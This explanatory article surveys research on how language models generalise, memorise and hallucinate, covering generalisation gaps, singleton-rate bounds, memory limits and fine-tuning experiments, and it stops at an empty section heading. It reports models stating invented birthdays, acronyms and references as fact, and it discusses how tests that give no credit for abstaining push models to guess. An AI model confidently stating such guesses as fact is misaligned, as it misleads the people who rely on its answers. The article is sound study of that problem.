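# Telling generalisation, overfitting and hallucination apart when a language model answers unseen inputs

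## What generalisation, overfitting and hallucination mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens already written, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token; the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y with m tokens is therefore a product, as in Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen's *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (2025):

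P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

This formula has no term for whether the text is true. The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. In later stages, known as fine-tuning, they train the model further to follow instructions and answer questions.

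To find out what a model has learned, an evaluator needs questions that were not in its training data. A held-out test is a set of questions that the evaluator keeps out of training and uses only to measure performance. A benchmark is a test that researchers publish with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare models on the same questions. Benchmark scores can rise fast. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reports that scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks released in 2018, rose from between 60 and 70 to over 90 in less than a year (NLP is natural language processing).

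Generalisation means using patterns learned from the training data to perform well on inputs that were not in it. Overfitting means fitting particular training or test examples so closely that performance drops on other examples of the same task. A hallucination is a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or unsupported by the source the user gave the model.

Generalisation and overfitting describe a model's performance over many inputs, so nobody can identify either from a single answer. A hallucination, however, is a single output. The three therefore don't belong on one scale running from overfitting, as too close a fit to the training data, through generalisation to hallucination, as too loose a fit. A model can generalise well and still hallucinate, or overfit badly and still produce a true sentence.

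### The generalisation gap

The standard measure of overfitting compares two averages. Call the penalty for an answer its loss. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is just the share of wrong answers. With training and held-out examples drawn from the same source,

generalisation gap = average loss on held-out examples − average loss on training examples.

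Suppose a model correctly answers 970 of 1,000 training questions and 150 of 200 held-out questions from the same collection. Its error is 3% on the training questions and 25% on the held-out questions, a gap of 22 percentage points. Part of its accuracy on the training questions does not carry over to the held-out ones.

Suppose another model correctly answers 620 of 1,000 training questions and 120 of 200 held-out ones. Its error rates are 38% and 40%, so the gap is 2 points. By this measure the model hardly overfits, yet it fails on 40% of new questions, compared with 25% for the first model. Mathematical guarantees about the gap also leave the error rate itself open, as Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) note about their own bounds in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*. The gap doesn't measure hallucination either. Of the 80 held-out questions this model fails, it might have answered 70 with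 "I don't know" (an abstention) and 10 with falsehoods, or all 80 with falsehoods. Evaluators therefore score wrong answers and abstentions separately.

A high overall score can hide a large gap between accuracy on training problems and accuracy on unseen ones. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained four small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on single-digit addition and subtraction, holding out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. Three of the networks answered every training problem correctly and failed all 40 attempts at the held-out ones, a gap of 100 percentage points. They still scored 98% across the full set of 200 problems.

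Held-out questions from the same source also represent only a mild kind of novelty. For decades researchers split a data set at random, trained on one part and tested on the other. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed more than 400 papers on generalisation, and the literature they describe is full of models with excellent scores on random splits that fail when the topic, the genre or the length of the text changes. Hupkes and colleagues distinguish six kinds of generalisation:

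- compositional: handling new combinations of familiar elements
- structural: producing or processing correct grammatical forms that training did not contain, such as the plural of an invented word
- across tasks: doing a task other than those used in training
- across languages: for example, training on labelled English data and testing in Japanese
- across domains: moving to other topics, styles or periods, such as reviews of a product that did not yet exist
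- robustness: solving the task itself, without relying on accidental regularities in the data

The last of these has a well-known failure. In one common task, a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first one or contradicts it. Researchers found that models could often answer correctly from the second sentence alone, partly because the people who wrote the contradictions often used negations.

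Anyone who claims that a model generalises needs to state how the test differs from the training data. Outsiders often cannot do this for the largest models, because developers do not publish the training data. That data may contain test questions, answers or close equivalents. This is called contamination, and it can make the test measure memory instead of generalisation.

### Inferred, recalled or guessed

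A language model can produce a given answer to an unseen question in three ways. It can infer the answer by applying a learned pattern to the new case, recall it by reproducing something stored from the training text, or guess it by producing something of the right form. Here, "infer", "recall" and "guess" describe only what the output depended on, not whether the model has a mind.

In an example of an inferred answer from Xu and colleagues, Alice's father is Bob, Bob's mother is Carol, and the question is what Carol is to Alice. The answer, "grandmother", follows from a rule about families, so this particular family need not have appeared in the training text.

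The capital of Canada works differently. No rule leads to Ottawa, so a model can only give that answer reliably if training stored it.

If a language model has not stored a person's birthday, it cannot infer the date from a general pattern, because birthdays are arbitrary facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues report asking a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article for general readers, compares this to sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled pictures, but it cannot learn to work out an animal's date of birth from any number of them.

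Whatever its origin, the answer may turn out true or false.

| Origin | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred | Carol is Alice's grandmother | The capital of Canada is Toronto, on the pattern that a country's largest city is its capital |
| Recalled | The capital of Canada is Ottawa | An error or an outdated statement, repeated from the training text |
| Guessed | The right birthday, by luck (1 chance in 365) | The three dates given for Kalai |

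In the strict sense, generalisation covers only the true inference. Every case in the right-hand column is a hallucination if the model states the falsehood as fact. Some of these hallucinations come from patterns that work well on other inputs.

The text of an answer may not show which row it belongs to. The wrong answer "Toronto" could be a bad inference, a copy of somebody's mistake, or a Canadian city's name filled in where a city was expected. A correct birthday reads the same whether the model stored it or guessed it by luck. In *Learned or Memorized?*, a study of models that write computer code, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that a model can produce a correct completion whether it memorised the passage or worked from general patterns.

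### Why memorisation is not the opposite of generalisation

Memorisation means that an output depends on one particular item having been in the training data. Classical machine learning theory treated it as a symptom of overfitting. On this view, a model that stores each example has found no pattern, and the remedy is regularisation, which restrains the model so that it cannot fit every detail.

Large neural networks do not behave that way. According to Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), networks for classifying images and text typically reached 95–100% accuracy on their training data, even where test accuracy was only 50–80%. The same learning methods reached over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, after researchers had replaced all its labels with random ones, which is possible only through memorisation. With the true labels, such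 methods produced the best image recognition of the time.

Feldman's explanation starts from rare cases. Photographs of birds fall into many subgroups by species, angle and background. A few subgroups are common and a great many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. In a data set of n photographs, many subgroups will appear exactly once. Storing the label of that one photograph helps with later photographs of the same subgroup if the subgroup's true frequency is around 1 in n, but gains nothing if the subgroup is so rare that it will practically never come up again. One photograph is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the learner does best by storing the label in both.

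Not fitting one-of-a-kind examples can greatly increase a learner's error rate. Feldman considered a case with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, where the frequency of each subgroup is inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law, which also roughly describes word frequencies). About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subgroup, and a learner that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, which is about 15%.

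He also gave memorisation a definition that one can measure. For training example i,

mem(i) = P(model gives the label of i, after training with i) − P(model gives the label of i, after training without i).

A photograph of a rare bird might be included in 100 training runs and left out of another 100. If 95 of the runs with the photograph and 20 of the runs without it yield the right species, its memorisation value is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, and Feldman would count the label as memorised (he suggests a threshold such as 0.5). For a common pigeon, the figures might be 98 and 97, and the value 0.01. The average of these values over examples and possible data sets equals the expected generalisation gap. A good learner should therefore show some gap on long-tailed data, so the gap alone does not prove harmful overfitting.

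Experiments with privacy methods fit this account. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect a trained model, and so limits memorisation. In results that Feldman cites, models trained with it scored 98% on handwritten digits, compared with 99.2% without it, and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% without it. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), lists further support from image classification and language tasks, but notes that memorising can hurt when many of the labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can also combine rare items it has memorised to answer correctly about new cases.

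The experiment with sums suggests the opposite. Barron and White's smallest network, with about 1,500 parameters, was the only one that solved the held-out problems, and it did so all 40 times. When they trained a network of the same width on 50 capital cities, it learned only 8.2% of them, while every larger network learned them all. Barron and White conclude that memorising and generalising compete. They plainly do at this scale, but the evidence for larger models is weak. The test used only four held-out problems, the largest network had some 10 million parameters while current models have billions, and the small network's "rule" gave no correct additions once the numbers ran up to 19. Barron and White themselves cite *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), which found that large language models can memorise much of their training data with no classical sign of overfitting.

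Xu and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two findings by dividing the information a model retains about its training data into three parts: general rules, arbitrary facts that the rules do not determine, and a residue that records which examples were in the training set. Only the residue contributes to the generalisation gap, and a model can discard it without loss. But the model has to store the facts, which compete with the rules for limited capacity.

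Their analysis gives the amount of information a model needs about each fact to keep its rate of accepting false claims low. If true claims are rare among the plausible ones, as one birthday is among 365 dates, and the model accepts every true claim, then it must accept false claims at a rate of at least e^(−R), where R is the information its confidence scores carry per fact, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Reducing that rate to 1% requires ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, or about 6.6 bits, per fact. Neither a small gap nor a perfect grasp of the rules reduces this requirement. The result assumes that facts follow no pattern, which suits birthdays better than most knowledge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reach a compatible conclusion by another route: details without repeated support in the training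 text lead to unavoidable errors in pre-training, while recurring regularities such as grammar do not.

### Disputes over the word "hallucination"

Researchers agree much less about hallucination than about the generalisation gap. The older usage comes from summarising and translating, where the model works from a text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the standard definition as output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Chatbots often answer without a source, so the test for them became whether the output is factually true. The two tests can give different results. If a document wrongly says Albert Einstein was born in Berlin, a summary that repeats the error is faithful to its source but false. Changing "Berlin" to "Ulm", his real birthplace, without comment would make the summary true but unfaithful. An evaluator therefore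 has to choose a standard before counting hallucinations.

Classifying hallucinations is difficult even with a fixed source. Kees van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, examined how researchers classify hallucinations and omissions when a program turns data into text, and proposed a synthesis based on logic. Omissions matter because a text can mislead without containing a false sentence. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to treating hallucination as a yes-or-no property. In a summary of a medical consultation, falsely reporting that the patient was vomiting could change the treatment, while falsely reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not.

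Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word for confident errors, because an answer that admits doubt warns the reader. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. Many published hallucination figures therefore combine confident errors with errors where the model expressed doubt.

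Kim and colleagues also classify confident errors by whether rewording the question, without adding information, brings out the right answer. They call an error a semantic illusion if some rewording does, and a confabulation if none does and the model never expresses doubt. For example, if a model names Toronto as Canada's capital under one phrasing and Ottawa under another, the error would be a semantic illusion. The label depends on how many rewordings one tries, since one more might always bring out the right answer.

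Others look for a single definition to cover every use. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes defining hallucination as inaccurate world modelling that is visible to the user in the output. The "world" may be a source document or reality. Some critics reject the word itself. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) collects objections to it, including that "hallucination" suggests misperception, whereas a language model produces text without regard to whether it is true.

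The choice of definition matters most in theoretical work. In the framework of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training data can produce, and everything else is a hallucination. For a model trained on text from Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia does not contain counts as a hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove within this framework that a model which produces statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate. The proof assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts, so it does not show that generalisation and hallucination are always inseparable. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but fails for statements about sums or grandmothers, because the examples in the training data make some unseen statements far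 more likely to be facts than others.

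## Could the answer be worked out, or did it have to be known?

An evaluator's first step is to sort test questions into those that a learned rule can answer and those that need an arbitrary fact. A model can compare 572 with 120,523 by applying a rule, but to give an obscure person's birthday it must have stored the date or look it up.

To decide whether an answer could be worked out or had to be known, the evaluator can imagine a different answer and ask what else would have to change. If 17 + 38 were 56, much of arithmetic would be wrong as well. If an obscure chemist had been born on 4 May instead of 9 June, hardly anything else would change, so the model had almost no other facts from which to work out the right date.

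Some questions need both a fact and a rule. To work out the day of the week on which the chemist was born, a model needs to know the date of birth and how the calendar works. The evaluator can separate the two by asking again with the date included. If the model fails without the date and succeeds with it, only the fact was missing. Similar questions can also differ in whether the answer can be worked out. What somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday is usually arbitrary, but *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* makes an exception for people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day.

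Questions that can be worked out from a rule need to be separated from those that require knowing a fact, because a total score mixes the two. Suppose a test has 100 questions of each kind. One model answers 90 rule questions and 30 fact questions correctly, and another answers 60 of each. Both score 60%, but the first is much more likely to solve a new rule question.

Spelling, grammar and date formats follow rules that models learn well, so an answer about an unknown fact has the right form whether or not it is true. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. All three answers were wrong, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy", which both follow the rule that the words must match the initials. With a sum, by contrast, the rules determine the answer itself as well as its form.

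A wrong answer to a rule question can still have several causes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". One likely reason is that models process tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled out the word and counted one D. Some rules also take too much computation to apply. For example, an encrypted message has definite content, but no feasible computation will recover it without the key.

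### From judging statements to producing them

In the theoretical half of their 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues explain why pre-training produces false statements even when the training text contains none. They compare writing valid statements with the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid, which they call "Is-It-Valid".

The set-up starts from a finite collection of plausible statements, divided into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Half of the test items for the classifier come from the same source as the training text and are all valid. The other half are errors, picked at random from E with equal probability. To turn a language model into a classifier, one looks up the probability p̂(x) that it gives to a statement x and applies a threshold:

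label x "valid" if p̂(x) > 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise,

where |E| is the number of errors. A model that spread all its probability evenly over the errors would give each of them exactly 1/|E|, so the classifier accepts only statements that score higher than that. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any language model

generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The generative error rate is the probability that the model writes an error. The term δ measures a narrow kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model's own statements score above the threshold and how often statements from the training source do.

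The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half test. Each error that the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. If the valid statements that the classifier rejects make up 20% of the training source, they make up 10% of the test. A calibrated model also puts at least 20% of its probability on low-scoring statements. There are only |V| valid statements and each low-scoring one gets at most 1/|E|, so very little of this probability can go to them and the rest goes to errors.

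For example, a source might produce the birthdays of 100 people, all equally often, and a model might have seen 80 of them. With 365 possible dates per person, there are 100 valid statements and 36,400 errors. The model generates each known birthday 1% of the time and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 7,300 possible statements about the other 20 people. Each of those statements then has a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400. The classifier therefore accepts the 80 known birthdays and rejects everything else, including 20 true statements, so it misclassifies 10% of the test. Since δ is zero, the bound is 2 × 10% − 100/36,400 ≈ 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365 ≈ 19.9%.

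Another model might state only the 80 birthdays it knows, each 1.25% of the time. It never makes an error, although its classifier still misclassifies 10% of the test. This is consistent with the theorem because all of the model's statements score above the threshold, compared with 80% of the source's. So δ is 20 percentage points, and the bound drops below zero.

Pre-training pushes models away from that second solution. The training loss is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training source, so it becomes infinite if a model gives a true statement zero probability. Kalai and colleagues also show that δ equals the size of the slope of the loss when all the above-threshold probabilities are scaled together. If δ were not zero, some rescaling would reduce the loss, so a flexible model trained to a minimum has a δ of zero. A small δ does not imply knowledge, however, because a model that gives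 every statement the same probability also has a δ of zero.

The bound covers every kind of error, including those a model makes because it cannot represent a rule. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", or the same sentence with "He", a trigram model has to predict the next word from "out of" alone, so it cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. Modern models complete both sentences correctly and rarely make spelling mistakes, because a good classifier can learn those patterns.

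### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts, the theory gives a number that one could in principle count in the training data. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of all other answers. The training text either gives that answer or abstains. If the text never answers a question, the training data contain no information about the answer, so one can imagine in the proof that it is picked only after training has ended. Any classifier will therefore be wrong half the time on average for such questions. Doubling that gives an error rate close to 100% on unseen questions, leaving aside abstentions.

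The remaining task is to estimate how often unseen questions come up. Alan Turing found a simple way to do this. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species, then the chance that the next bird belongs to an unrecorded species is about 20%. The equivalent for facts is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With N training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

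error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

In the main example of Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The share of facts that appear once provides an estimate of how many others are missing from the data. The model may have stored the once-only facts, so its errors may be about other birthdays. The calculation assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. If they ask more about obscure people, the error rate will be higher.

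The figure of 20% leaves out the smaller terms, which can be large in practice. For birthdays m is 364, so 2/m is about 0.5 percentage points. With δ at zero, the full formula gives the following results:

| Training examples (N) | Singleton rate | Last term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Guaranteed minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 20% | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

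With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the formula guarantees nothing. N counts only examples of the type under study, so the guarantee for a narrow class of facts could be weak even if the training set is very large.

Most of this weakness probably comes from the proof, because the last term makes generous allowances for the singleton rate being a poor estimate and for the model making lucky guesses. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that nearly meets the bound. It memorises every answer in the training data. For an unseen question, it abstains as often as the training text would and otherwise picks an answer at random. With a singleton rate of 20%, its error rate is at most 21.2% for a million examples and 20.1% for 100 million. Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, because this model copies how often the text abstains rather than abstaining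 whenever it lacks the answer.

An earlier version of the theorem is in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala presented at a computer science conference in 2024. It did not include questions or abstentions: the model simply produced statements. Its bound, again with 99% probability, was

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts/possible hallucinations) − 7/√n,

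where n is the number of training documents. The last term is much smaller than in the newer theorem, only 0.7 points for a million documents. But the term before it makes the bound useless for birthdays, because 300/364 is 82 points. The older theorem suits facts with vast numbers of false alternatives, such as who ate what, where, when and why. If half of all posts about meals appeared only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of its statements about meals.

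*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often facts appeared in the training data. The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before. Each model was trained on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This slope of one half is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration also rose.

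Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies and deliberately made some of them less calibrated by repeating a few training examples. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but would have kept improving without the repetition. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. The experiments support the general link between singletons, calibration and hallucination, but miscalibration does not reliably reduce errors. The exact coefficients also varied a lot between models and data sets, so a singleton rate is not a reliable way to predict a particular model's error rate.

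### How much memory a fact takes

The singleton theorem concerns facts that the model never saw, but even seeing every fact is not enough if the model cannot store them all. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study this storage problem as membership testing, which means deciding whether an item belongs to a given list. The list contains all the true claims, and the training data include every one. All other plausible claims count as false, so no fact is unknown. The model may reject any claim, and its only limit is memory.

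In 1970, Burton Bloom described a compact way to store a list that never misses a listed item but sometimes accepts an unlisted one. Guo and Li prove that a language model with limited memory should make similar mistakes. If training penalises its confidence scores in the usual way, the best use of memory is to give most false claims a score of zero and the rest the same high score as every true claim. No confidence threshold can then exclude those high-scoring false claims without also excluding all the true ones.

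Small transformers trained on 15,145 random strings of 15 letters roughly showed the predicted pattern. Some unlisted strings scored as high as listed ones. The models used only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the losses they reached.

Xu and colleagues use the same set-up to derive their minimum rate of accepted false claims, e^(−R). With R = 3 nats per fact, the minimum is e^(−3) ≈ 5.0%. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so at that rate the model accepts about 0.050 × 364 ≈ 18 of them along with the right one. If it picks one of the accepted dates at random, it will be right about one time in 19. Each extra nat divides the number of wrong dates it accepts by about 2.7.

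The formula is exact only in the limit where true claims become vanishingly rare. It is a good approximation when one date in 365 is true and R = 3. But storing a date in full takes ln 365 ≈ 5.9 nats, and a model with that much memory per person can reject every wrong date, whereas the formula still predicts that it will accept about one.

Rules compete with facts for this memory. Xu and colleagues express their three-part division of what a model retains through the mutual information between the model W and its training set S, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

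I(W; S) = I(W; Θ) + I(W; B | Θ) + I(W; K | Z).

Θ stands for the rules, B for the arbitrary facts, Z for everything that follows from the two together, and K for which items were selected for the training set. The first term measures rule learning, the second measures memory for facts beyond what the rules imply, and the third measures excess memorisation, the paper's name for the model's record of which items were selected.

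Suppose a model can retain 50,000 nats about a world with 10,000 birthdays. If it stores nothing else, it has 5 nats per birthday and must accept at least 0.7% of the false dates, or about 2.5 per person. If learning the rules takes 20,000 nats, only 3 nats per birthday remain, and the model must accept at least 18 false dates per person. Excess memorisation would leave even less for birthdays.

Xu and colleagues tested whether real networks show this competition by training transformers with 0.66 million to 18.4 million parameters on an artificial world of entities and relations. In the main experiments, every network saw 24,704 arbitrary facts and some of the facts that followed from combining them by rules, such as the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother. The researchers set the threshold for accepting a fact at the lowest score of any true fact, so every true fact passed, and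 counted how many false versions of the arbitrary facts also passed.

When the number of rules rose from 16 to 256 and then to 6,400, while the number of facts stayed the same, networks of a given size generally accepted more false claims. Adding more rule-based examples to the training data did not always help. Small and medium-sized networks usually needed an intermediate share of these examples, while larger ones did well over a wider range. In a version with 1,024 rules, the larger networks had few false positives and near-perfect accuracy on unseen rule-based facts.

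These results agree with the theory only in direction, because the researchers did not measure how much information the networks devoted to rules or facts. The threshold also depends on a single fact, so if a network learns one true fact badly, the threshold drops and more false claims pass. The mathematics assumes that facts are random and independent of the rules, and the result for the shared budget requires the model to accept every true fact. The bounds give the memory a task requires, but they do not predict how training will divide a model's memory.

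### Assumptions about the data

The assumption of error-free training text is harmless, because mistakes in the text would only add to the model's errors. The assumption that facts are random matters more, because a person's name gives clues to their nationality, and their profession gives clues to their degree. With such clues, a model can do better than the arbitrary-facts theorem allows, but it can also draw the wrong conclusion from them, as discussed in a later section.

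Singletons are also harder to count than the definition suggests. Kalai and colleagues assume that each fact can be written in only one way, but in ordinary text a birthday can appear in many forms, which an evaluator would have to recognise as the same fact. Developers also remove duplicates before training, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton. Outsiders cannot count singletons if the training data is unpublished. The singleton rate is therefore more useful for judging which types of fact are risky than for calculating an error rate. For example, dates that appear only in a single obituary are riskier than capitals, because nearly all capitals appear many times.

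### Why abstention offers a way out

The bounds of Kalai and colleagues concern pre-trained models because only pre-training pushes δ towards zero. Later training has other objectives and can make a model less calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces two charts from OpenAI's technical report that show this for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a form of later training that rewards preferred answers, but matched it less closely afterwards. Confidence in a multiple-choice answer is not quite the same as the theorem's δ.

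*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a simple program that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with the theorem because the program gives that response far more often than it appears in ordinary text, which makes the program badly calibrated. On this view, hallucination is inevitable only for well-calibrated pre-trained models. Kalai and colleagues argue that it persists after later training largely because tests give no credit for abstaining.

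Guo and Li offer the main challenge to this account. They argue that abstaining at the right moments also takes memory, because a model must tell the facts it has stored from those it has not. OpenAI's general-interest article, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that it can be easy for a small model to know its limits, since a model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas one that knows some has to work out how confident it should be. Most questions put to a large model are about things it partly knows.

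In the birthday example, a model with 3 nats of memory per person could avoid wrong dates by storing about half of the birthdays in full, at 5.9 nats each, and declining to answer about everyone else. For 13-digit numbers, which take about 30 nats each, the same memory would cover only a tenth of the list. Guo and Li prove that, in the limit as the number of plausible alternatives grows, no fixed amount of memory per fact can rule out false positives unless the model rejects everything.

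So a model can escape the bound by abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues claim, but this becomes more demanding as the number of alternatives grows. Guo and Li also argue that ordinary training may not find this solution, because under the usual loss, accepting some false claims makes better use of memory than forgetting facts. Their argument applies to what a model stores in its parameters, and they agree that a model that can consult an outside source does not face the same limit.

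### Invented references

Chatbots are known for citing books and articles that do not exist, which at first seems hard to reconcile with the singleton theorem. Publications seldom appear only once. As *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* points out, even an uncited paper is usually listed on its author's web page and in several indexes. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, although neither that paper nor the later one in *Nature* reports a count.

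This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate. A singleton rate near zero means that missing facts do not force the model to make errors, but errors can still have other causes. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store references. A database of titles compiled from the same training text would be more reliable.

An experiment by Guo and Li supports limited memory as one cause. They trained a small add-on to the language model Qwen3.5-2B to recognise 10,000 real ISBNs, the 13-digit numbers that identify books. The false examples used real publishers' prefixes, so they looked genuine. For the error levels it reached, the model needed 14–22% more information than the theoretical minimum, about the same as for random 13-digit numbers. Its earlier training helped it learn faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off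 between memory and errors. The experiment shows that a model can confuse real items with plausible inventions even when all the real ones were in its training data, so an evaluator who finds an invented reference cannot conclude that the model never saw the real one. Because the add-on was small, the experiment does not show how much memory a full-sized model devotes to references.

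## Why true and false inferences can come from the same learned association

Many questions fall between sums, whose answers follow from a rule, and birthdays, which are arbitrary. For example, someone's home city is a strong clue to which language they speak, but does not determine it.

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on the sentence "Raul lives in Paris", and a user later asks which language Raul speaks. The model answers "French", although the prompt mentions neither French nor Paris. Drawing a consequence from facts learned in training, rather than facts stated in the prompt, is called out-of-context reasoning. Now suppose that several other Parisians in the training text happened to program in Java. If the model answers that Raul programs in Java too, it has again inferred something about him from what appeared with Paris in training, even though living in Paris is no reason to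 use Java.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to Berglund and colleagues, who in 2023 fine-tuned a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, examined which layers of OLMo-7B were involved in inferring a person's language from their city. After fine-tuning on sentences such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", parts of the early and middle layers held the new link from John Doe to Tokyo. Later layers then used a link learned in pre-training to get from Tokyo to Japanese.

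### Fine-tuning on related and unrelated pairs

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same process also produces false inferences. They invented 100 people in five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared two attributes, such as living in Paris and speaking French. The training text gave the first attribute for all 100 people, but the second for only four people in each group. They then asked the model for the second attribute of the other 80 people.

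One version of the data paired cities with their real languages, and another paired them with wrong ones, such as Tokyo with Marathi. Three more paired attributes that have no causal connection: country of birth with programming language, profession with a disliked colour, and sport with a type of music. For example, everyone in one group might come from Brazil and code in Assembly.

The model's probabilities rank ten candidate answers, five for each of two attributes, from 0 (most probable) to 9 (least probable). The score is the rank of the expected answer. A random order gives an average score of 4.5. A model that has learned only that the answer must be a programming language, and guesses among the five, averages 2.0.

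| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

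All five models inferred the real languages almost perfectly. Of the 20 scores for wrong or unrelated pairs, 17 are better than 2.0, so four examples per group were usually enough for the models to extend these associations to new people as well. But the strength of the effect varies a lot. OLMo-7B's 1.84 for colours is hardly better than guessing among the five colours, and Qwen-2-7B apparently failed to learn two of the associations.

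The scores also reflect the effect at its strongest, because Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates (the size of the steps in training) for each model and pair and reported the best test score. In a second experiment, they used 500 real names from PopQA, a collection of factual questions, and paired ten birthplaces with ten sports at random. The average ranks ran from 0.68 for Gemma-2-9B to 3.30 for Qwen-2-7B, compared with 4.5 for guessing among the ten sports.

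Whether these inferences should be called hallucinations is debatable. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, argue that language models are useful partly because they draw probable but uncertain conclusions. If a text says that Mary grew up in France, attended French schools and wrote books in French, a model should assume that French is her native language. In the data of Huang and colleagues, all the Brazilians whose programming language was given used the same one, so even a careful reader might guess that the next Brazilian uses it too. The mistake would be to state this guess as a fact, and the ranks do not show whether the models would do that, because "I don't know" was not among the candidates.

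### How a one-layer model extends an association

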